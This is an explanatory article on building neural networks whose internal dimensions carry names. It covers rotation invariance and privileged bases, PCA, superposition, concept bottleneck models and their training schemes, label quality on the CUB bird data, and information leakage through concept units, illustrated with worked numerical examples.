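# Neural networks built so that their internal dimensions have names

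## What it takes for an internal dimension to have a name

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a species, through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Designers choose the steps, and training sets the constants in them, called weights, by automatically adjusting them on many examples. In an ordinary network, nobody decides what the numbers between input and output stand for. Researchers who want to know have to work it out from the finished network, which is called post-hoc interpretability. The alternative is to build the network so that particular internal numbers, called named dimensions, have a meaning from the start.

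In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's internal numbers to memory locations in a compiled program whose variable names are missing. A statement such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are, and a trained network amounts to a very large number of such statements.

### Layers, activations, channels and directions

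A small image classifier might take a photograph of a bird, 32 pixels on a side, and return one score for "crow" and one for "gull". Its first layer, or stage of arithmetic, is convolutional. The layer has eight filters, each a patch of weights three pixels wide and three high, and slides every filter across the picture. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. An activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then replaces any negative sum with zero. One filter's results over the whole picture form a map called a channel, so this layer has eight channels.

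The next layer averages each channel over the picture and computes two weighted sums, h₁ and h₂, of the eight averages. Each sum is an activation, the number that a unit outputs for a given input, and the pair h = (h₁, h₂) is the layer's activation vector. We can plot each photograph as a dot on a plane, with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical. Each coordinate is a dimension of the layer, and the set of axes is the layer's basis. A direction is an arrow on this plane at any angle, which represents a weighted combination of h₁ and h₂. A last layer computes the crow score as 2h₁ − h₂ and the gull score with a separate set of weights.

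Suppose training happened to make h₁ rise with the blackness of the wing and h₂ with the hook of the beak. "Black wing" is then a fair name for the horizontal axis. A photograph with h = (3, 1) has a crow score of 5. But a feature need not lie along an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features generally as directions. It uses a familiar example from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". Gender is a direction in that space, and it need not line up with any single coordinate.

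### Why an axis has no guaranteed meaning

Write f for everything the classifier does up to h and g for everything after, so that its output for a photograph x is g(f(x)). Let Q be an orthogonal matrix: a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles. Its transpose Qᵀ undoes it, so QᵀQ is the identity, and therefore

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ Q f(x)).

If a network computes Q f(x) in the middle instead of f(x), where Q is an orthogonal matrix, and applies Qᵀ at the start of the next step, its output stays the same for every input, although all its intermediate values may change.

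Suppose we rotate the activations and weights by 45 degrees, using Q = (1/√2)[[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The activation vector (3, 1) becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and the crow weights (2, −1) become about (2.12, 0.71). The score is still 5. But the new first coordinate is wing minus beak, divided by √2, and the second is wing plus beak, divided by √2, so the name "black wing" fits neither. Since h₁ and h₂ are plain weighted sums, the rotation can be absorbed into the weights before and after them. The original and rotated networks then have the same design, and no test of their species predictions could tell them apart.

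The argument also holds for full-scale transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer carries a vector for each fragment of text through a series of blocks. Each block reads that vector and adds its own result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that any orthogonal matrix Q can rotate the stream without changing the model's output, provided that the weights that write to the stream take a factor Q and those that read from it take Qᵀ. The same Q must be used from the first embedding to the final output, because each block adds to what earlier blocks wrote. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation doesn't affect the nonlinear step inside each block, because Q cancels before the vector reaches that step and returns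 after it. Between blocks, normalisation divides the vector by its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. Some models also subtract the mean of the coordinates or multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. These operations depend on the axes, so Ashkboos and colleagues move them into the neighbouring weights before applying the rotation.

Comparing two networks coordinate by coordinate can be misleading. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) compared the 896-dimensional activations of one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with rotated copies of themselves. The squared difference reached about 700,000 at full rotation, while two measures that ignore rotation stayed at zero. Separate training runs seem to produce similar rotations on their own. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute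 the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that one matrix, fitted on a single batch of activations, translates between them. A given dimension therefore can't be expected to mean the same thing in two training runs unless something in the network's design fixes its meaning.

Some layers do have special axes. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it matters whether a rotation comes before or after it. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The filters of the convolutional layer therefore cannot absorb a rotation of their eight channels. One can still rotate the channels after the ReLU and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing any output, but this requires an extra matrix, so the layer no longer has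 the same design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. Olah compares the effect to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what an axis means, though there may be no clear answer.

Training can also favour particular axes even when the network's design does not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer of a transformer with 1,280 residual dimensions. If features lay in random directions, the values across coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the same activations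 were viewed in a randomly rotated basis. Yet rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss of about 3.02 nats, and models with random rotations built in from the start trained just as well. The tentative explanation for the extreme values is Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. These results do not show that the outlying coordinates correspond to recognisable concepts. In an image network, one can test whether concepts align with the axes by rotating the axes and counting the nameable units that remain.

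### Three sources of a name

To give an axis a fixed meaning, a designer needs some quantity that changes when the axis turns, and labels can supply it. For example, people could grade the blackness of the wing in each training photograph, and training could penalise the squared difference between h₁ and the grade. For the photograph with h = (3, 1) and a grade of 3, the penalty is zero. In the rotated network h₁ is 1.41 and the penalty is about 2.5, so the penalty distinguishes the two networks even though their species scores are identical. Concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and then compute their answer from those concepts, are based on this idea. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 report from Guide Labs, the company that trained the language model Steerling-8B with concepts inside it, describes a concept as a variable that the model computes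 with, paired with a card for the human reader. The card contains a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words, and it exists before the model does.

Statistics of the data can fix the axes without any labels. The standard tool is principal component analysis, or PCA. Collect the activation vectors of many photographs, subtract their average, and compute the covariance matrix C. Its diagonal entries are the variances of h₁ and h₂, and its off-diagonal entry measures how far the two rise and fall together. Along a direction v of length one, the variance of the data is vᵀCv. The direction with the largest variance satisfies the eigenvector equation

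C v = λ v,

where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. PCA takes the eigenvectors in order of decreasing λ, each at right angles to the rest.

Let h₁ and h₂ each have variance 2 and covariance 1, so their covariance matrix is C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The eigenvalues solve (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, which gives 3 and 1. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so the direction (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 3. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the direction (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1. The total variance is 4, and (1, 1)/√2 explains 75% of it.

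The 45-degree turn produced these same axes, up to sign. PCA has selected the basis in which each coordinate mixes wing and beak, because black wings tend to come with hooked beaks in this collection. "Direction of greatest variance" is an exact name, and anyone with the data can recompute the direction, but it is not a concept a person would recognise in a bird. The direction also depends on the collection. If wing and beak were uncorrelated, PCA would return the wing and beak axes when the variances were 3 and 2, but it could not single out any axes when the variances were equal, because every direction would then satisfy the eigenvector equation.

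Engineers value the components for their order. *IrekoGPT* (2026), on compressing language models, explains that keeping only the leading eigenvectors minimises the squared error of reconstruction. If a photograph's activations differ from the average by (3, 1), keeping only the leading component changes that difference to (2, 2). Ashkboos and colleagues choose their Q by PCA and then delete the coordinates with the least variance. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had been given no examples of. PCA can evidently identify which dimensions a network can do without, but this doesn't show what the remaining ones represent.

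The remaining source of names is inspecting the network after training, without changing it. A researcher can collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they share. Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from the activations. The usual obstacle is that a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in toy networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all were often present, but represented more when each was rare. One response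 to superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on a finished model's activations to rewrite them as a few active features from a large set.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In the rotated bird classifier, both coordinates respond to wing and beak, but the two features have two dimensions and do not overlap. Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains real networks. Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which presents itself as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network InceptionV1. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

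Names found by inspection call for caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. More encouragingly, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons of language models are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a large language model. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the test was easy because the contrast was with random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations simulated from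 its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage.

A description can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a unit but miss the unit's effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron that adds the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

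### Five conditions on a name

Guide Labs' report gives a definition with five conditions that can be used to judge a name from any of these sources. The definition is relative, because whoever makes the claim must specify which outputs the named variables are supposed to explain, which interventions count, how much error is tolerable and how much of the output the names must cover. It does not require the whole network to be intelligible. Strictly, the definition applies to a training procedure that reliably produces models meeting the conditions, so it does not cover a unit that somebody names afterwards, though one can still test that unit against the same five conditions.

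The named variable must take part in computing the output, a condition this report calls nativeness. This condition fails most often with probes. If the bird classifier's channels recorded the colour of the sky, a probe could read it from them with perfect accuracy even if the later layers did not use it. A principal component meets the condition once an engineer has rotated the network's weights into the new basis, but not if it exists only in a researcher's plot.

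Agreement requires the stated effect of a variable to match the effect of actually changing it. If Δ is the observed change in a score and Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, computed without running the altered network, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a tolerance ξ. In the bird classifier, "black wing" contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the crow score, so setting it to zero should lower the score by 6, and it does, from 5 to −1. If a ReLU follows the crow score, the altered score is 0 instead of −1, so the observed drop is only 5 and the explanation holds only for a tolerance of 1 or more. This is why concept layers often feed a linear output, where ξ can be zero.

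An intervention proves little if it puts the network in a state unlike anything in its training. Guide Labs' condition of validity therefore allows a concept variable to be set only to values within the range that occurs, or to values sampled in training. If the wing activation runs from 0 to 4 across the training photographs, setting it to 50 shows how the later layers extrapolate but little about how they treat wings. The same applies to changes to the input. Covering the wing with a grey rectangle tests the effect of a missing wing only if the classifier was trained on images with such rectangles.

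All of this can be true and the name can still be wrong. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its numerical effect on the output is exactly as stated, but the label is incomplete. This surplus information is called leakage, and it violates the condition of interpretation, which requires the description to be accurate. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this condition. It defines a concept as a symbol tied to a set of examples so that each determines the other: "red" picks out certain objects, and "red" is what those objects have in common. Replacing "red" with the Latin "rubrum" preserves the tie, but replacing it with "unum" (Latin for "one") does not. A network is interpretable to a person if translating its result into human terms gives the same answer the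 person would reach from a translation of the inputs. Checking this for every possible input is infeasible because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The paper shows that checking a smaller set of concepts can suffice, but only if those concepts keep the information that the task needs.

Coverage, the last of the five, is how much of the output the named variables account for. In Guide Labs' notation, a score is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a residual ρ that no concept explains, and the named part must reach a stated fraction ζ. Suppose the bird classifier also had an unnamed path into the crow score. The wing contributes 6 and the beak −1, so the named variables contribute 7 units by absolute size. They account for seven eighths of the total if ρ is 1, but only a fifth if ρ is 28. The sum is exact in both cases, but in the second the named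 variables explain very little of the score.

The 75% in the PCA example is the leading component's share of the variance in the activations, so it is not a figure of this kind. With crow weights of (2, −1) and no residual, the variance of the crow score over the photographs is 6. The leading component, (1, 1)/√2, accounts for only 1.5 of that, or 25%, and the minor component accounts for the other 4.5.

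## Training a layer to predict named concepts

Labels fix an axis because training penalises any difference between a unit's activation and its label. In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first and then the answer from those attributes, but networks trained straight from pixels to answers later overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a method for converting almost any network into one that predicts concepts first and then the answer from them. It showed that a modern network can work this way with little or no loss of accuracy, and that a person can then correct its answer one concept at a time.

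### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

This method needs training examples labelled with both the answer y and a list c of k concept values. The builder resizes one layer of the network to k units, adds a loss that pulls the activation of unit j towards the value of concept j, and gives the later layers only those k activations as input. As in the bird classifier, f is the part of the network up to these units and g is the part after them (Koh and colleagues swap the two letters). Only training requires concept labels, because the network predicts the concepts itself on a new image.

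Let L_C measure the error on one concept and L_Y the error on the answer. The independent scheme trains the two parts separately, with g learning from the true concept values:

f̂ = argmin over f of Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(fⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

ĝ = argmin over g of Σᵢ L_Y(g(cᵢ), yᵢ).

Here g first receives predicted concepts when the network goes into use. The sequential scheme trains f in the same way, freezes it, and trains g on its predictions, so that g can learn to discount concepts that f predicts badly:

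ĝ = argmin over g of Σᵢ L_Y(g(f̂(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

The joint scheme trains both parts at once, by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(g(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(fⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The weight λ sets how strongly joint training penalizes departures from the labels. With a squared loss, moving an activation 0.3 away from its label adds 0.09λ to the total loss. When λ is 1, that move lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error on the answer by more than 0.09. When λ is 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.0009. As λ approaches zero, the scheme becomes ordinary training, which doesn't tie the units to their names. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential scheme.

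### The x-ray and bird experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the schemes on two tasks. The first used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of knee arthritis. Each data point is one knee of one patient at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training and the test data. The network predicted the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts were findings that radiologists had graded: bone spurs and hardened bone at four places each, and narrowing of the joint space on two sides. The data held eight more findings, but at least 95% of the x-rays did not show them, and including them made the grading worse. In this experiment, f was ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and g was a small three-layer network. The weight λ was 1.

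The second task was to tell apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB collection, the usual test set for this kind of model. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Here f was a larger image network, Inception-v3, g was a single linear layer, and λ was 0.01. In both tasks, Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate answers while keeping concept accuracy high.

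The x-ray columns below give the root mean square error (RMSE), and the bird columns give the fraction of wrong predictions. A standard network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
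| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse. The joint and sequential networks did slightly better than the standard one, and the independent network's lead was smaller than its variation between training runs. On the birds, the bottleneck increased the error, and joint training reduced that increase from 6.5 percentage points to 2.4. The lowest bird error, 0.162, came from a network that learned the concepts as a side task, with no bottleneck. In that design the answer does not depend on the predicted concepts, so changing one has no effect on the answer, and the concepts fail the condition of nativeness.

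A bottleneck can also save training data. On the x-rays, a sequential network with a quarter of the data matched a standard network with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a linear model in which the concepts depend on d inputs with noise variance σ_C², and the answer depends on the k concepts with noise variance σ_Y². With ample data, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, relative to that of a standard model, is at most

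((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.1. The bottleneck helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are much less noisy than the answers.

Concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network had an error of 0.627, compared with 0.482 for the joint network. Each attribute belongs to several species, so it had appeared against several backgrounds during training.

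The probe results are the most direct evidence on whether to name dimensions in advance or look for them later. On the birds, probes made about three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck units. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives no credit for correctly predicting that a concept is absent, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the units. On the x-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the units. These probes were linear, and a more flexible one might narrow the gap. But even an accurate probe only provides a direction for reading a concept, while a bottleneck unit also lets people change the network's estimate of that concept without changing the others.

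### Correcting one concept by hand

The following numbers are invented, and g is a plain weighted sum of three of the ten concepts. The network looks at a knee and predicts a bone spur of grade 2, joint space narrowing of grade 1 and bone hardening of grade 0.5. It computes the severity as

0.2 + 0.5 × spur + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.2 × hardening = 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9,

which rounds to 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The other two values stay as they were, the sum falls to 0.9, and the revised grade is 1. In the real networks g is non-linear, so the effect of deleting a spur depends on the other nine findings. The correction also concerns only the network's estimate. Swelling may help to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong value for it may improve the prediction, although removing the swelling from the knee would not cure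 the disease.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent network did best with all ten corrected, though it was slightly worse than the others with none corrected. Its second part, g, had been trained on true values, which are what the corrections supply. The other two schemes train g on predictions, which have a different distribution.

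Inserting the true concepts can also increase a network's error, as Koh and colleagues found, to a slight degree, when they trained a joint x-ray network with λ at 0.01 instead of 1. They also found that a linear g gained less from corrections than the three-layer version, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand, and they could not explain why. A builder who wants a correctable network therefore has to measure the effect of corrections directly, because accuracy on the answers and the concepts does not predict it.

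Yes-or-no concepts raise a further difficulty, because the sequential and joint schemes pass g an unbounded score for each bird attribute, and "yes" has no obvious value on that scale. Koh and colleagues substituted the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no", which keeps the unit within the range g was trained on, as the condition of validity requires. Converting scores to probabilities before passing them to g made corrections more effective but raised the joint network's error from 0.199 to 0.224. Corrections substantially improved accuracy on the birds, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected, where one group might be all the wing colours. The experiments simulated an expert who never errs, and no radiologist or birdwatcher took part.

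### Labels for each image or for each class

Training the layer requires data labelled with concept values, which few collections have. Labelling m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. Of the 123 papers since 2020 that they surveyed, 72 used CUB, a set of bird photographs. Much of the evidence about concept bottlenecks therefore depends on how people labelled that one set.

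The original bird labels came from crowd workers, one per photograph, who often disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow photograph received it. All photographs of a species therefore have the same concept labels, even those where the wing is out of sight.

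Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-wide labels match the labels of the individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. A network that reported only what each picture shows would therefore score about 82% on concepts, but published models score about 95%. They can reach that figure by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a bottleneck on the labels of individual photographs instead, its concept accuracy was 80% and its species accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. Classifiers given each photograph's labels, but no image, identified the species only 37.5% of the time. That figure is not a strict ceiling on the accuracy these concepts allow, because the labels are noisy and an image shows finer differences than yes-or-no labels can record.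 But much of the usual species accuracy of 70% or more must come from something other than the annotated concepts.

In a modified network, each concept score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which showed where the evidence for that concept came from. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the decisive patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often predicted body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is the best clue to the species. When each photograph had its own labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

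Other tests gave similar results. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six types of concept bottleneck on synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. On photographs of everyday objects and animals with labelled parts, most of the models had concept accuracies of 96% or 97%, but a common method for locating the evidence for a concept placed less than 8% of it inside the relevant part. The share varied with the method but was low with all three they tried. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, also describe attacks that use small changes to the pixels to delete a concept or insert a false one while the final answer stays the same.

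The x-ray experiment is better evidence that a unit can track a finding, because radiologists graded each knee separately and two knees with the same severity can have different concept values. But its labels still depend partly on the severity the network is trained to predict. The study assessed most findings only in patients who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee, and the data set records zeros for everyone else, so some zeros mean that nobody checked for the finding. Judging a claim of named dimensions therefore requires knowing how the labels were made before considering how accurately the network predicts them.

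### When the concept list is incomplete

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a concept set incomplete when its concepts cannot fully explain the answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of clothing pictures, where no rule can separate T-shirts, pullovers and shirts if the only relevant concept is "tops".

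Class accuracy depends on how much the units can express. Alshami and colleagues tested networks on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, so even the true concept values support an accuracy of only about 12%. Networks that round every concept to yes or no before predicting the class reached 9% or 10%, although they predicted 98% of the concepts correctly. An ordinary bottleneck, whose units output graded values, reached 71%, close to the 77% of an unrestricted network. The accuracy beyond what the true concept values support must come from leakage. On the birds, where the list of concepts is longer, the ordinary bottleneck reached 70% and the unrestricted network 73%. The most accurate variant on the birds reached 74% but had the lowest concept accuracy, 72%.

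Skirzyński and colleagues isolated the effect of a missing concept with computer-drawn robots, whose type depends on known features such as foot shape. With the right list of concepts, a bottleneck scored 84.5%, rising to 92% when they corrected all its concept predictions. An unrestricted network scored 88%. They then replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific kinds of foot, as an annotator who had seen only those six might do. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of an unlisted kind. The bottleneck now scored 77.6%, or 85.7% with all concepts corrected. On robots with unlisted feet, it scored only 77% even after correction, because all six foot concepts were correctly marked "absent" and no unit could represent the actual foot shape.

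One remedy is to give g additional, unnamed inputs. Koh and colleagues had already noted that these inputs may also carry information about a named concept, so correcting the concept changes only part of what the network uses. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit reliance on the unnamed inputs through regularisation, a penalty applied during training. They also let the builder specify which concepts and answers each concept may influence, so setting "clothes" to absent can automatically lower the value for "tops". When concepts were missing, their networks were as accurate as unrestricted ones.

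Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the unnamed path but make it respond to corrections. Their network treats the named and unnamed values as draws from one joint Gaussian distribution and learns how they vary together. When a user corrects a concept by an amount Δ, an unnamed value z moves by

(Cov(z, c) / Var(c)) × Δ,

in the simplest case of one concept and one unnamed value. If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance 1, raising the concept by 2 raises z by 1.2. On several benchmarks with incomplete lists, these networks predicted better than competing designs and remained correctable. The unnamed values still have no names, however, so they count against coverage.

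The concept embedding model, or CEM, dates from 2022 and gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. For concept j, the network computes one vector for presence, v⁺, and one for absence, v⁻, along with a probability p, and passes on the blend

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

A correction sets p to 0 or 1, but both vectors are computed from the image and can carry any information that helps predict the answer. Only p is named, not the individual coordinates of v. To measure the effect, Saralajew and colleagues compared a CEM with a classifier given only the CEM's concept probabilities. With labels for each photograph, the CEM identified 67.5% of the birds and the classifier identified 52.2%.

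This extra freedom tends to weaken corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that a CEM gained less from true concept values on the birds than a plain bottleneck did. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that several designs that did not respond to corrections with an incomplete concept list did respond when they had all 112 bird concepts. CEMs trained without random practice corrections still improved very little. On the robots with the missing foot concept, correcting every concept raised a CEM's score only from 85.8% to 87.6%, so the richer representation did not make up for its absence.

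### Concepts from language and vision-language models

Many builders have no concept labels and get them from other AI models. A language model can list visible features for each class name, and a vision-language model such as CLIP can then score how well each phrase fits an image. CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, and the similarity between an image and a phrase is the concept's value. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the main designs. A label-free concept bottleneck model trains its concept layer to reproduce CLIP's scores, then fits a sparse linear layer to predict the answer. LaBo, short for "language in a bottle", applies the linear layer directly to CLIP's scores, without training a concept layer. VLG-CBM uses an object detector that takes text descriptions and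 returns a yes or no, with a box around the evidence.

Debole and colleagues gave all three designs the same concept lists from human experts, so that only the labelling differed. On some tasks the machine labels differed considerably from the experts' labels, and networks often gave correct answers using poor concepts. The accuracy of the answers was only weakly related to the quality of the concepts.

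In some designs, the concept layer does not limit which answers the network can learn to give. Let e be the vector that an image network produces. If the concept layer multiplies e by a matrix A and the answer layer multiplies the result by a matrix B, the output is We, where W = BA. When A has as many independent rows as e has coordinates, some B exists for every possible W, whatever the concepts are. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with one concept list made of random letters and another made of terms from Roman law. Linear models with either list correctly classified more than 85% of images on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes.

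They then inserted a ReLU into the concept layer so that the two matrices no longer merge, and accuracy with random strings fell by about 25 points. It was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so a nonlinearity makes accuracy depend more on the names but does not show that the names are valid. Sensible concepts gave 82.3%, or 85.5% when the network also learned to imitate an unrestricted classifier, which reached 91.3%. With the strongest image network they tried, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the unrestricted classifier 96.6%. A concept bottleneck can therefore be highly accurate in 2026, but a test with meaningless names is needed to measure how much of that accuracy depends on the concepts.

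Correcting the concept values exposes the same weakness. When CLIP labelled the robot concepts, a label-free model scored 71.9%. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced all its concept values with the true ones, and the score fell to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own predictions to yes or no, which adds no new information, lowered the score by a similar amount. The answer layer had relied on small differences in the activations that had little to do with the named concepts.

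Another approach leaves the vision-language model unchanged and searches for a small set of phrases whose vectors add up to the image's vector. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, note that such a search may choose "vehicle" as one of the phrases for an image of a cat. They require the phrases to follow one branch of a hierarchy, such as "animal", "mammal", "cat", and this recovered the correct concepts more often.

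A small number of expert labels also helps. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) collected expert labels for some of the images and used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers values from nearby examples, to extend the labels to other images with similar vectors. Expert labels on as little as 1% of the images produced more accurate concepts than a vision-language model alone.

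A language model can also replace the expert in making corrections. In the robot experiments, a language model and a simulated expert each got about 80% of the concepts right. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, but the language model's produced only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across concepts, whereas the language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

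## Testing whether a unit carries only what its name says

A concept unit can classify its concept correctly in every photograph and still pass other information to later layers. Concept accuracy does not measure this leakage, because it depends only on whether each activation falls on the correct side of a threshold. Debole and colleagues give the example of a network that encodes the name of a basketball team in its activation for "young" and uses that information to predict "male".

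### How two correct predictions can differ

Imagine a bottleneck that has to separate crows from blackbirds, with equal numbers of each, and has only one concept, "black wing". Both species have black wings, so the label is 1 for every photograph and the true concept is useless for the task. The unit outputs 0.71 for crows and 0.62 for blackbirds. Anything above 0.5 counts as "present", so its concept accuracy is 100%. The final classifier computes

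crow score − blackbird score = 100 × (activation − 0.665),

which is 4.5 for a crow and −4.5 for a blackbird. It identifies every bird correctly from a concept that the two species share.

Joint training favors this arrangement because it lowers the total loss. Lowering the activation for a blackbird from 0.71 to 0.62 raises the usual loss for a concept that is present, −ln(activation), from 0.34 to 0.48. With the concept weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this adds only 0.0014 to the total loss, while the loss on the answer falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.01.

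The number in "black wing: 0.71" identifies the species, though a reader might take it to mean that the network is fairly confident about the wing. If the reader corrects the activation to its true value of 1, the score difference becomes 33.5 for both species, and the classifier labels every bird a crow.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) points out that this kind of leak requires graded values. It describes an early demonstration in which a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both concepts are absent for the other eight digits, half of which are odd, so any accuracy above chance on those digits must come from small differences between the graded values.

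### Task leakage and leakage between concepts

The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. Task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than its true value does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed scores based on this comparison. In the form that *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives, with ĉᵢ for the prediction and cᵢ for the true value, the score for concept i is

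CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In the crow example, the activation gives 1 bit about the species and the label gives none, so the score is 1, the highest possible.

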